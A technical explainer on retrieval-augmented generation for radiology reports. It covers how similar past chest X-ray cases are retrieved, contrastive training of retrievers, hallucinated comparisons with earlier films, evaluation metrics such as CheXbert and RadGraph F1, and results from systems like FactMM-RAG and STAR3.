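# Retrieval-augmented generation for medical reports: using similar past cases to ground what a language model writes

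## Medical reports, the models that draft them, and what retrieval adds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for medical reports, a program searches a database of other patients' examinations for ones that resemble a new scan, and a language model drafts the new report with the search results added to its input. Most of the research concerns chest X-rays, because the large public collections of images with reports are of chest X-rays. The technique comes from outside medicine, where AI researchers described it in 2020 as a way to answer questions from Wikipedia. Unlike an encyclopedia article, a past report describes one particular patient. It can show how a condition tends to look and what radiologists tend to write about it, but only the new patient's own images and record can show what that patient has.

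### What a radiology report contains

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, writes a report after each examination, and the doctor who ordered it uses the report to decide on care. No universal format exists. Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, a review of the field, give the outline that the European Society of Radiology recommends: the reason for the referral, the technique, the findings, and a conclusion or "impression". The findings describe everything the radiologist observes, including things nobody was looking for. The impression states the diagnosis in a line or two, or ranks the likely ones. For a breathless patient the findings might read "The heart is mildly enlarged. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax", and the impression "Small left effusion, probably heart failure". (A pleural effusion is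 fluid between the lung and the chest wall; a pneumothorax is air in the same space.)

Many sentences in a report are negative, like the one about pneumothorax, and they tell the referring doctor that the radiologist looked for the problem. Practice varies. The scoping review *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared six sets of guidelines, and only three recommended reporting normal findings.

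Five of the six recommended a comparison with earlier examinations, which is routine in a hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR*, explain that radiologists at one Boston hospital can see a short text on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination, and the earlier images while they dictate. The workstation can show those images beside the new one. Phrases such as "unchanged" or "has increased since" are therefore common in real reports, but a model that receives a single image has no basis for writing them.

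### How a model drafts a report, and what goes wrong

Most report-writing models have an encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into text. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) describes a common type of encoder that cuts the image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. The decoder is a language model that produces the report one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the encoder's output and the words already written. Developers train the model on many images paired with radiologists' reports, adjusting its weights to make the radiologists' wording more probable. A model that writes reports using only its weights and the patient's data, without consulting a database, is called a parametric model.

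Drafting a medical report from an image is harder than captioning an ordinary photograph. Sloan and colleagues point out that chest X-rays closely resemble one another, that a disease may occupy a small patch of the image, and that most sentences in most reports describe normal anatomy. A model that misses the diseased patch describes an abnormal case as normal. The systems of around 2018 wrote rigid text and often repeated phrases from their training reports where they didn't fit.

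A hallucination is a statement in a generated report that the patient's images and record do not support. For example, a model might receive only an X-ray that shows a small left effusion and no other findings, and write "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged from the prior study. Pacemaker in place." The effusion is right, but there is no pacemaker. "Unchanged" is a different kind of error. The effusion may really be unchanged, but the model had no earlier image to compare it with. In *RA-RRG*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) call this a comparative hallucination. They found "unchanged" in 24% and "previous" in 23% of the chest X-ray reports that PromptMRG, an earlier model, produced after training on reports by radiologists who had the earlier films.

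### Retrieval-augmented generation

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation and introduced its basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that the knowledge in an ordinary language model's weights is hard to revise or trace to a source, so they gave a model a second store of knowledge outside its weights. This store was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words.

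A retriever selects passages for each question. It has one encoder for questions and one for passages, and both produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text so that related items lie close together. Write *q(x)* for the embedding of the question *x* and *d(z)* for that of a passage *z*. The retriever's probability for a passage rises with the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up:

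p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The top-k passages, those with the highest scores, go on to the generator, a language model with 400 million weights. (Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training.) The generator receives the question and a passage joined into one text. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* is a weighted average over the passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-k passages z

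The system gives more weight to passages that fit the question well. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge, it answered 44.5% of questions exactly right, compared with 36.6% for the best model that relied on its weights alone, which was many times larger. Human judges compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions and found the retrieval system's version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the version from a generator without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The researchers could also update the system's information without retraining it by replacing the index with a newer one.

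When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items correctly. The generator uses both the retrieved text and information stored in its weights. This matters for medicine because including a source in the prompt doesn't prove that a given sentence in the output came from it.

### One X-ray through the chain

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at a hospital short of breath and has one frontal chest X-ray. The hospital keeps a case database, which stores earlier patients' images and reports.

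An image encoder turns the patient's X-ray into an embedding. The program has already done the same for every stored case. Park and colleagues' system searches with embeddings of 768 numbers.

*Search.* The retriever compares her embedding with the stored ones. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, that is, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. With only two numbers per image, a new case at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a stored case at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against one at (1, 0), so the first ranks higher. Whether a high score means clinical likeness depends on how developers trained the encoder. Say that k is 3 and these reports come back:

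- "Moderate left pleural effusion. Enlarged heart."
- "Small left effusion. Heart mildly enlarged. Pacemaker in place, stable since the previous study."
- "Enlarged heart. No effusion."

*Insert.* The program assembles a prompt from an instruction, the three reports and, if the generator accepts images, the X-ray itself.

*Write.* The generator drafts: "The heart is mildly enlarged. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

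That is a good outcome, but the four steps don't guarantee it. The three reports differ on the effusion, and only her X-ray can show whether she has one. The second report also mentions a pacemaker. If her draft had included it, that would have been a retrieval-induced hallucination, an unsupported finding that also appears in the retrieved reports. Researchers have measured how often such copying does harm.

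Designs differ at every step. Park and colleagues retrieve short phrases, such as "mild cardiomegaly", from a store of 243,064 distinct phrases. Their generator receives the retrieved phrases but not the image, and they accept that it therefore cannot correct a wrong phrase picked by the retriever.

### Three kinds of retrieved material

A system can also fetch the same patient's earlier examinations, or reference texts such as guidelines and textbooks. The chain of steps stays much the same, but these sources can justify different claims from those that similar past cases can justify.

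If the woman had a chest X-ray in March, the report from it is evidence about her. It can support a statement such as "the effusion has grown", which another patient's report cannot, and it can confirm that she has a pacemaker. But it may be out of date, since an effusion seen in March may be gone by June.

A guideline applies to a class of patients. For example, it might set the size above which a lung nodule warrants a follow-up scan. The guideline can help a radiologist decide what to recommend after finding and measuring a nodule, but it can't show whether a patient has one. It can also go out of date.

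Similar cases from other patients are the main subject of research on retrieval for report writing, and the hardest of the three to weigh. *Mind the gap*, a 2026 review of image search in radiology, describes them as "precedents with known outcomes" that help a radiologist with rare or complex conditions. They are also, to some extent, evidence about the new patient: if nine of the ten most similar cases had an effusion, she may well have one too. But the search chose those cases because her image resembles theirs, so this evidence comes from her own image and is only as good as the encoder's ability to tell images with an effusion from images without. If the encoder has matched on body build or on how the patient stood, nine out of ten means very little. Some of what the reports contain is also unrelated to the resemblance, such as "stable since the previous study", which compares two studies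 of a different patient.

### Two datasets

Nearly all the chest X-ray experiments use one or both of two American collections.

MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson and colleagues released in 2019, holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients who came through the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. That is about three and a half examinations per patient, and the release preserves their order in time, so researchers can give a model a patient's earlier images. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues replaced names and dates with underscores. They also removed the segment with clinical information from the hospital record, so a report may draw on information that a model trained on the collection never receives. *RTEX*, a study that used both collections, notes that headings such as "history" or "technique" appear in only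 some reports.

IU X-Ray, from Indiana University, is far smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports in the version Sloan and colleagues describe. Each patient has one examination, and its report has sections for indication, comparison, findings and impression. All the patients were outpatients, so the dataset lacks the portable X-rays and central lines seen on hospital wards. Researchers often train a system on MIMIC-CXR and use IU X-Ray to check whether it still works on another institution's patients.

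### Scoring a draft against a radiologist's report

Researchers usually score a draft automatically by comparing it with the reference, the report that the radiologist wrote for the same image. Precision is the share of the draft's content that also appears in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's content that also appears in the draft. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

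The oldest metrics count words. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In an example from Park and colleagues, the reference is "Bilateral pleural effusions are present" and the draft is "Bilateral pleural effusions are not present". All five words of the reference occur in order in the six-word draft, so recall is 5/5 and precision is 5/6. Plain F1 would be 0.91, and the version of ROUGE-L that Park and colleagues used, which appears to weight recall somewhat more, gives 0.92. BLEU-1, a related metric that counts matching single words, gives 0.83. The draft scores near the top even though it contradicts the reference. "Fluid in both pleural spaces", which agrees with the reference, shares only one word with it and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.20.

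Clinical metrics try to compare content. CheXbert (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) is a language model that reads a report and assigns 14 labels: twelve abnormalities, one for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". It marks each label positive, negative, uncertain or blank, except "no finding", which can only be positive or blank. CheXbert F1 measures the agreement between the draft's labels and those of the reference. Researchers, including Park and colleagues, commonly count uncertain and blank labels as negative.

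In an invented example, the reference report reads: "Small left pleural effusion with atelectasis. Mild cardiomegaly. No consolidation or pneumothorax." (Atelectasis is partial collapse of a lung, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus.) The draft reads: "Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Pulmonary oedema and consolidation. No pneumothorax."

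| Label | Reference | Draft | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | positive | positive | correct |
| Cardiomegaly | positive | positive | correct |
| Atelectasis | positive | blank | missed |
| Oedema | blank | positive | false alarm |
| Consolidation | negative | positive | false alarm |
| Pneumothorax | negative | negative | no effect |

Two of the draft's four positive labels are correct, so precision is 0.50. The draft includes two of the reference's three positive labels, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. The draft also puts the effusion on the wrong side, but this error doesn't lower the scores because the labels don't record sides.

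Studies average F1 over a test set in several ways. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common conditions dominate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the conditions, giving rare and common ones equal weight. Example-based F1 averages over reports. On the same MIMIC-CXR test images, Park and colleagues' system had a micro-F1 of 58.5, a macro-F1 of 41.7 and an example-based F1 of 50.7. Some studies report only five labels (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion), which the 2026 review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists as F1-5. CheXbert F1 scores cannot be compared unless the studies state the averaging method and labels used.

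The labeller also makes mistakes. Smit and colleagues tested it on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had labelled. Its average F1 was 0.798, close to the 0.805 that a radiologist scored when judged against a colleague. Its F1 was 0.940 for atelectasis but only 0.534 for the catch-all label "pleural other".

RadGraph F1 measures finer detail. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, had radiologists mark up 500 reports and trained a model to do the same. The model marks each relevant term as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It then links the terms with three relations: one term modifies another, an observation is located at a body part, or one observation suggests another. In the usual form of the metric, two terms match if their word and type agree, and two relations match if their type and both their ends agree. The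 score is the average of the F1 for terms and the F1 for relations. The wrong-sided effusion now lowers the score, since "left" and "right" do not match.

CheXbert F1 falls to zero on the contradictory pair because the reference is positive for effusion and the draft is negative. RadGraph F1 also drops because "effusions" changes from present to absent, but the draft would still get partial credit for "bilateral" and "pleural".

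All of these metrics compare text with text, and none checks the image. The reference report is one radiologist's reading, and Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3–5% for such reports. It also contains comparisons with earlier films, which a single-image model should leave out. Park and colleagues' system mostly omits these comparisons, and they give this as one reason for its low word-overlap scores. On MIMIC-CXR, its ROUGE-L was 24.9, against 30.6 for the parametric model LLaVA-Rad, but its CheXbert micro-F1 was slightly higher, at 58.5 against 57.3.

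## Finding similar cases in the database

A case database stores an embedding for each examination. Comparing a new X-ray with 125,417 stored cases, at 768 numbers per embedding, takes about 96 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a small fraction of a second. For databases of many millions of cases, programs often use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters closest to the new case. This is faster but can miss the true nearest neighbour. In *Improving Medical Multi-modal Contrastive Learning with Expert Annotations*, Kumar and Marttinen (2024) indexed their reports with FAISS, a software library that offers both kinds of search, and passed the five closest reports to a language model.

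A top-k search always returns k cases, even if nothing in the database resembles the new image. The program still passes on the k closest matches, so a search with a normal image can return reports of disease.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose an encoder described each chest X-ray with three numbers: the width of the chest, the height of the diaphragm, and the amount of fluid at the bottom of the lungs. (In a real embedding, a single number rarely has such a neat meaning.) The breathless 71-year-old woman, who has a small effusion, gets (6, 3, 2). The database holds three cases:

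| Case | Embedding | Report | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | "No effusion." | 0.94 |
| B | (2, 6, 3) | "Small effusion." | 0.73 |
| C | (0, 3, 4) | "Moderate effusion." | 0.49 |

For case A, the inner product is 6×4 + 3×3 + 2×0 = 33. The two embeddings have lengths 7 and 5, so the cosine is 33/35, or 0.94. Case A ranks first by a wide margin because that patient's build is similar to hers. With k = 1, the generator would receive only case A's report, which says "No effusion", although she has an effusion.

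The arithmetic is correct, but two of the three numbers describe anatomy, and they are large enough to dominate the scores. If the encoder gave fluid five times as much weight, the woman's embedding would be (6, 3, 10) and the scores would change to 0.55 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.86 for C. Training an encoder for medical search does something like this on a far larger scale.

Kumar and Marttinen showed that an encoder can do badly without such training. They tested CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and captions from the internet, on chest X-rays from Open-I, the public release of the Indiana collection. The cosines between images of different groups (normal, enlarged heart, atelectasis, opacity) were close to 1. CLIP had learned to distinguish much more varied images, so it represented all chest X-rays as nearly the same. Further training on MIMIC-CXR lowered these cosines considerably.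 Kumar and Marttinen then added recordings of where radiologists had looked on about a thousand of the images, and the average cosine between normal and abnormal groups fell to between 0.36 and 0.40.

The choice of encoder also affects the finished report. In *LaB-RAG*, Song, Subramanyam and colleagues (2024) tried two encoders in an otherwise identical system. The generated findings had a CheXbert F1 of 0.524 with an encoder trained on chest X-rays and 0.430 with one trained on everyday photographs.

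### Contrastive training

Most medical retrievers learn from pairs of images and reports by contrastive training. Developers take a batch of images with their reports and adjust the encoders so that each image scores higher with its own report than with the other reports in the batch. Write *v*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i*, *t*ⱼ for that of report *j*, and *s* for their cosine. The loss for image *i*, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

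Lᵢ = −log [ exp( s(vᵢ, tᵢ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( s(vᵢ, tⱼ) / τ ) ], summed over all reports j in the batch

The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right report. The loss is 0 when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its own report and 0.4 and 0.2 with two others. The right report's share is 0.40 at τ = 1 but 0.87 at τ = 0.1. Developers usually also compute the loss in the other direction, from each report to all the images, and average the two.

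This method has a serious flaw for finding similar cases. If two patients in a batch both have a small left effusion, either report would fit either image, but the loss treats the other patient's report as wrong and pushes it away. In *MedProbCLIP*, Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss these "false negatives" and propose embeddings that include uncertainty. Their encoder produces an average and a variance for each number in the embedding, so an ambiguous image covers a region and can lie near several reports at once.

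Recall@k is the share of searches in which the right item appears among the top k results. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, the model ranked the image's own report first in 21.0% of searches. The figure was 17.1% for CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays, under the same training conditions, and 14.3% for plain CLIP trained on the same data.

These very low scores measure whether the search finds the patient's own report, so a suitable report from another patient counts as a failure. In a hospital, a new patient's report isn't in the database because nobody has written it yet, so a more useful test would measure whether the nearest report from someone else fits the patient.

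### Searching with images or with text

The simplest design compares a new X-ray with stored ones and retrieves the reports that belong to the most similar, so it needs no text encoder. The same approach works for three-dimensional scans. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) used a CT encoder to find scans with similar groups of lesions. Its precision in the top three matches was 0.595, against 0.534 for an earlier baseline, so about four in ten of the scans it returned had the wrong kind of lesion.

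In image-to-text search, the program compares the new image directly with the stored reports. A report contains what a radiologist thought worth mentioning and leaves out most of the patient's build, which should help with the problem in the toy example. But the image and text encoders must place their embeddings in a shared space, and contrastive training does this imperfectly. Kumar and Marttinen found that X-rays and reports still occupied separate regions of that space, which is called the modality gap. Their best encoder ranked the exact report first in only 4.4% of searches on Open-I.

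Text-to-text search requires some text about the new patient. *PerFact* (2026), a system for brain MRI reports, derives a sentence of facts from the scan and uses its embedding to search stored reports from the same family of diseases. A person can easily inspect the fact sentence, but any error in it carries over into the search. The text encoder can also miss important differences. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) point out in *QureRadEmbed* that general biomedical similarity can overlook side, lobe, severity, size and certainty. An encoder that organises text by topic places "small left effusion" close to "large right effusion". When tested on matching a report's findings to its impression, their radiology-specific encoder ranked the right impression first in 10.5% of searches on Open-I, compared with 6.6% for the model they started from. On CT reports the figures were 42.9% and 31.4%.

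Some systems combine image and text similarity scores. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) did this on a selected subset of MIMIC-CXR and reported a Recall@5 above 0.95 for clinically relevant findings. This result isn't comparable with the figures above, because retrieving a case with the same finding is much easier than retrieving one particular report. The stored text embeddings also came from impressions, and a new patient has no impression to search with until a person or a model writes one.

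### Searching by predicted disease

A program can also guess the diseases first and then look for cases that have them. Song and colleagues' system does this after an ordinary image search:

1. An encoder turns the new X-ray into an embedding, and the program ranks all stored cases by cosine similarity.
2. Small classifiers predict from the same embedding which of the 14 CheXbert labels apply. A fifteenth label, "other", covers cases with none.
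3. The program discards every stored case whose set of labels differs from the predicted set.
4. The five highest-ranked cases that remain go to the generator, together with their labels and the predicted labels of the new image.

With plain image search, the generated findings on MIMIC-CXR had a CheXbert F1 of 0.409. The label filter alone raised this to 0.504, and the full system reached the 0.524 mentioned earlier. The classifiers and the image search used the same embedding, but the classifiers picked out the part of it that relates to disease, as the extra weight on fluid did in the toy example.

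The filter depends on how accurate the predicted labels are. The classifiers' F1 was 0.73 for pleural effusion but 0.12 for pneumothorax and 0.04 for pneumonia, so for some dangerous conditions the search will often use the wrong labels. If the classifiers predict an impossible combination, such as "no finding" together with atelectasis, the filter can return no cases. Song and colleagues also tried a softer version, which ranks cases by how many positive labels they share with the prediction and always returns some cases. It scored 0.513. When they replaced the predictions with labels from the radiologist's report, F1 rose to 0.942. This result is partly circular, because CheXbert F1 measures agreement on those same labels.

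Song and colleagues describe an older system, Pragmatic Retrieval, that matches stored text by labels from the image and from the indication (the stated reason for the scan) instead of using image similarity.

### Searching by region, earlier examination and clinical question

An embedding of a whole X-ray mixes information about the heart, both lungs, the bones and any tubes, so a single similarity score can't show that two patients have very similar hearts but very different lungs. *RadIR* (2025) describes a retriever for chest X-rays and chest CT that accepts the name of a body part along with the image, so the search can rank cases by the similarity of that part alone.

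*Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval* (Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi, 2026) describes STAR3, a system that searches separately for each region and uses the patient's earlier X-ray and the indication.

A detector first locates up to 29 regions in the new X-ray and in the earlier one, and produces an embedding for each. For every region, the model combines the new embedding with the old one, so the result can reflect a change such as a growing effusion. If the patient has no earlier X-ray, the model uses a placeholder learned in training. It then adds information from the indication, giving more weight to words relevant to the region. One classifier predicts whether the report should mention the region, and another whether the region looks normal or abnormal. If it looks normal, the model searches only stored sentences about normal anatomy; otherwise,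 it searches only those about abnormalities.

That last split prevents some gross mismatches, but retrieval can't correct the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labels the lung base normal, the search can't return any sentence about an effusion, however similar it is.

Training includes "hard negatives", which are sentences that describe the same region and nearly match the correct sentence but reverse one finding, such as "no effusion" for "effusion". The loss for each is max(0, γ − (s⁺ − s⁻)), where *s*⁺ is the score of the correct sentence and *s*⁻ is the score of the reversed one. The loss is zero once the correct sentence leads by the margin γ. Hard negatives target errors that ordinary contrastive training can easily leave uncorrected, because a random batch seldom contains two sentences that differ only by a "no".

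The results also show how much the exact-match test understates a retriever's performance. STAR3 ranked the exact sentence first in 19.7% of searches on the MIMIC-CXR test set, but the figure was 74.6% when Sloan and colleagues also accepted sentences with the same clinical labels. Searching a smaller pool of 500 test samples raised exact-match Recall@1 to 28.2%.

On the full test set, STAR3 scores 19.7% and BioViL-T, an earlier model that also learned from pairs of X-rays over time, scores 2.8%. But STAR3's score appears to count sentences about single regions, while BioViL-T had to find whole reports, so I would not read the gap as a sevenfold improvement.

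The experiments compare several ways of including the indication but never leave out the earlier X-ray, so they don't show how much the X-ray contributes.

When several retrieved sentences describe the same finding, STAR3 prefers those with words like "new", "stable" or "unchanged". This helps when the patient has an earlier X-ray for comparison, but on a first examination it could introduce hallucinated comparisons with earlier X-rays.

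### FactMM-RAG: training on factual overlap

Contrastive training treats only an image's own report as a correct match. *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces FactMM-RAG, which replaces that assumption with a definition of which other patients' reports count as similar.

They ran RadGraph, the tool that extracts clinical terms and relations from reports, over the training reports. For two reports *q* and *d*, they counted the extracted items that both contain and calculated

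s(q, d) = 2 × (items in both) / (items in q + items in d)

If one report has 10 items, the other has 14 and they share 6, the overlap is (2 × 6)/(10 + 14) = 0.5. Two reports form a positive pair if their overlap exceeds a threshold δ. Sun and colleagues also tried a second threshold, on the share of five CheXbert labels on which the reports agree. To save computing time, they kept only the two best partners for each report.

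Each report belongs to an image, so a pair of similar reports also says that the first patient's image should retrieve the second patient's case. The encoder turns the new image into an embedding **q**, and each stored image with its report into a single embedding **d**. Training minimises

L = −Σ log [ exp( cos(**q**, **d⁺**) / τ ) / ( exp( cos(**q**, **d⁺**) / τ ) + Σ exp( cos(**q**, **d⁻**) / τ ) ) ]

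**d⁺** is a case from the positive pairs or the image's own case, **d⁻** is any other case in the batch, and τ is 0.01. The outer sum runs over all images and their positive cases. A later round of training adds harder negatives. The reports define the pairs only during training. In use, the retriever receives only the new image, so it has to infer from the pixels what the reports would have in common.

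The program fetches the single best case and gives its report, with the new image, to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. The prompt introduces the text as "a report of a related patient". Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA on this format and excluded the patient's own reports from the search, including those from other examinations. They used 125,417 training pairs and 1,624 test pairs from MIMIC-CXR, plus 1,000 test pairs from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. CheXbert F1, which is computed with the CheXbert labeller, is the micro-average over five conditions here.

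| Retriever | CheXbert F1, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1, MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.234 | 0.371 |
| GLoRIA | 0.476 | 0.232 | 0.397 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.501 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.502 | 0.233 | 0.380 |
| CLIP | 0.507 | 0.241 | 0.381 |
| MedCLIP | 0.517 | 0.238 | 0.408 |
| Med-MARVEL | 0.537 | 0.237 | 0.454 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.602 | 0.257 | 0.475 |
| Oracle | 0.972 | 0.523 | 0.951 |

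On MIMIC-CXR, most of the earlier retrievers barely improved the reports, and GLoRIA made them slightly worse, so adding similar cases is not enough by itself. The most useful comparison is with Med-MARVEL, which has the same encoder design but was trained only with each image's own report. The increase from Med-MARVEL's 0.537 to 0.602 is the best estimate of how much the factual pairs contributed.

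Some of that gain may come from using RadGraph both to choose the training pairs and to score the results. Sun and colleagues also scored the results with CheXbert, but no radiologist read the drafts. ROUGE-L rose only from 0.306 to 0.307. Starting the retriever from a different set of general-purpose weights lowered CheXbert F1 from 0.602 to 0.572, a drop nearly half as large as the gain over Med-MARVEL.

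Raising the similarity threshold improved the reports at first, because the pairs became more alike, but the benefit levelled off once the threshold excluded many useful pairs. RadGraph overlap alone worked about as well as overlap combined with strict agreement on labels.

Sun and colleagues also tested using the retrieved report as the answer, without a generator. FactMM-RAG scored 0.605 on CheXbert F1 this way, slightly higher than with the generator, and 0.249 on RadGraph F1, slightly lower. With CLIP as the retriever, copying the report scored 0.341 on CheXbert F1, and adding the generator raised this to 0.507. So the generator made up for a poor retriever by relying on the image, but it did not improve the CheXbert score when the retriever was good.

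In one of their examples, these scores miss an error. The patient had small effusions on both sides and a pacemaker with two leads. The retrieved report described fluid on both sides and a pacemaker with three leads. The draft correctly described two leads but mentioned only the left effusion, yet all four of its positive CheXbert labels were correct.

### What the oracle shows

The oracle in the last row of the table is a retriever that uses the radiologist's report for the test image, which a real retriever wouldn't have. It picks the stored report that best matches the radiologist's, scoring each by the sum of its RadGraph F1 and its share of matching CheXbert labels. LLaVA then receives that report and the image as usual. This estimates how good the drafts could get with this database and generator if the search were ideal.

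By this measure, the room for improvement is large, from 0.602 to 0.972. The database evidently contains a report with the right five labels for nearly every test patient, and the generator will use it. Finding such a report is unsurprising, because five yes-or-no labels allow only 32 combinations and the database holds over 125,000 reports.

The RadGraph F1 results are less encouraging. Even the oracle scores only 0.523, and copying its chosen report without the generator scores 0.429. So the best match among all those patients still differs from the new patient's report in much of its detail. Some of the difference is in wording or in comparisons with earlier films, but some is in findings such as where a line ends or how large an effusion is. A better search cannot supply those findings, because they are specific to the new patient and have to come from the new image.

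The oracle result does not show that a real retriever could come close to 0.972. The oracle uses the correct labels to choose a report, and the generator can then read those labels from the report. LLaVA was also trained with oracle-chosen reports in this condition, where copying their labels was nearly always right. A real retriever has to infer the labels from the X-ray, which is the original diagnostic problem. Some effusions are too faint to see on the image, and the radiologist may have known about them from an earlier scan.

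A system could exceed the oracle's RadGraph score by drawing on several reports, since the oracle supplies only one, or by using a generator that interprets the image better.

### Degraded and unfamiliar images

All the results so far come from reasonably clean test images, mostly from the hospital that supplied the training data. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Contrastive Learning Models for Medical Image-Report Retrieval*, Deanda, Masupalli and colleagues (2025) took 1,770 X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR validation set, covered part of each at a random position, and checked whether the right report still appeared in the top five.

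| Share of image covered | CXR-CLIP | CXR-RePaiR | MedCLIP | General-purpose CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 46.9% | 13.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 9% | 37.4% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 20.4% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 49% | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Random guessing would score 0.5%, so general-purpose CLIP was useless even on complete images. CXR-CLIP lost almost a quarter of its successes when 9% of the image was covered by a square with sides 30% as long as the image's. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since the covered area sometimes contains the disease. MedCLIP's success rate stayed steady, but this means little because it was only 1%. MedCLIP did comparatively well in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where any report with the right content counted as a success.

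Noise, blur and crooked positioning are more common in hospital images than black squares. Elallaf and colleagues tested four such changes and found random noise the most damaging, with every model deteriorating substantially even at mild levels. The performance of their uncertainty-based encoder usually fell more smoothly than that of the others. The encoder also lets the program decline to answer when the match is uncertain, and its error rate rose only gradually as they made it answer a larger share of the queries. In report writing, declining would mean drafting from the image alone.

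Larger training sets have not clearly made chest X-ray search more robust to distortion. *Open-PMC-18M* (2025) trained encoders on a very large collection of medical images and captions, then measured how well search performance held up under distortion. It found significant improvements over at least one earlier model on retinal and pathology images, but none on the chest X-ray dataset MIMIC-CXR.

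Even sharp images can lead to poor matches if they come from another hospital. The clearest evidence comes from pathology, where laboratories use different stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders on tissue images. For nine of them, an image's 200 nearest neighbours depended more on its medical centre than on its cancer type. The laboratory affects the search here as the patient's build did in the toy example. Developers have since tried to remove this effect from existing encoders through further training, as in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Researchers who build search systems for brain MRI face the same problem with scanners and scanning protocols, according to *Acquisition of interpretable domain information during brain MR image harmonization* (2025).

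For chest X-rays, Song and colleagues found in early trials that each encoder worked much better on the collection it was trained on, so they used a different one for each dataset. FactMM-RAG's results on CheXpert are consistent with this. Its CheXbert F1 fell from 0.602 on the Boston data to 0.475 on the Stanford data. The generator without retrieval fell by a similar amount, from 0.496 to 0.371, so retrieval still added about 0.10. But the advantage of the factual training shrank, and FactMM-RAG and Med-MARVEL tied at 0.185 on RadGraph F1.

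## What is retrieved: whole reports, sentences, phrases or labels

One of the reports retrieved for the breathless woman contains the sentence "Pacemaker in place, stable since the previous study." A system could give its generator the whole report, only that sentence, the phrase "pacemaker in place", or just the label "support devices". The whole report includes all of the other patient's reported findings, while the sentence includes only the pacemaker and a comparison with that patient's earlier film. The phrase omits the comparison. The label doesn't even specify a pacemaker, because CheXbert uses the same label for a feeding tube. Smaller units carry over less from the other patient, but they also contain less of what a report needs, so the generator has to get the rest elsewhere.

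### Copying the nearest report

Some early retrieval systems had no generator. *Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Endo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) described CXR-RePaiR, which compares the embedding of a new X-ray with those of stored reports and outputs the best match word for word. It can also assemble a report from separately chosen sentences. The approach relies on chest X-ray reports covering a limited range of findings, so a report that fits the new patient may already exist. CXR-RePaiR had an average F1 of 0.352 on the Stanford collection CheXpert. With a compressed set of reports, it ran 70% faster than the best generative model of the time.

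A copied report reads well because a radiologist wrote it, but it often refers to the other patient's earlier films. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) lists 18 keywords that radiologists use for such comparisons, including "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". At least one appeared in 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports. Some uses did not compare films, such as "degenerative changes" in the spine, but a system that copies from this collection will very often make unfounded comparisons with earlier films.

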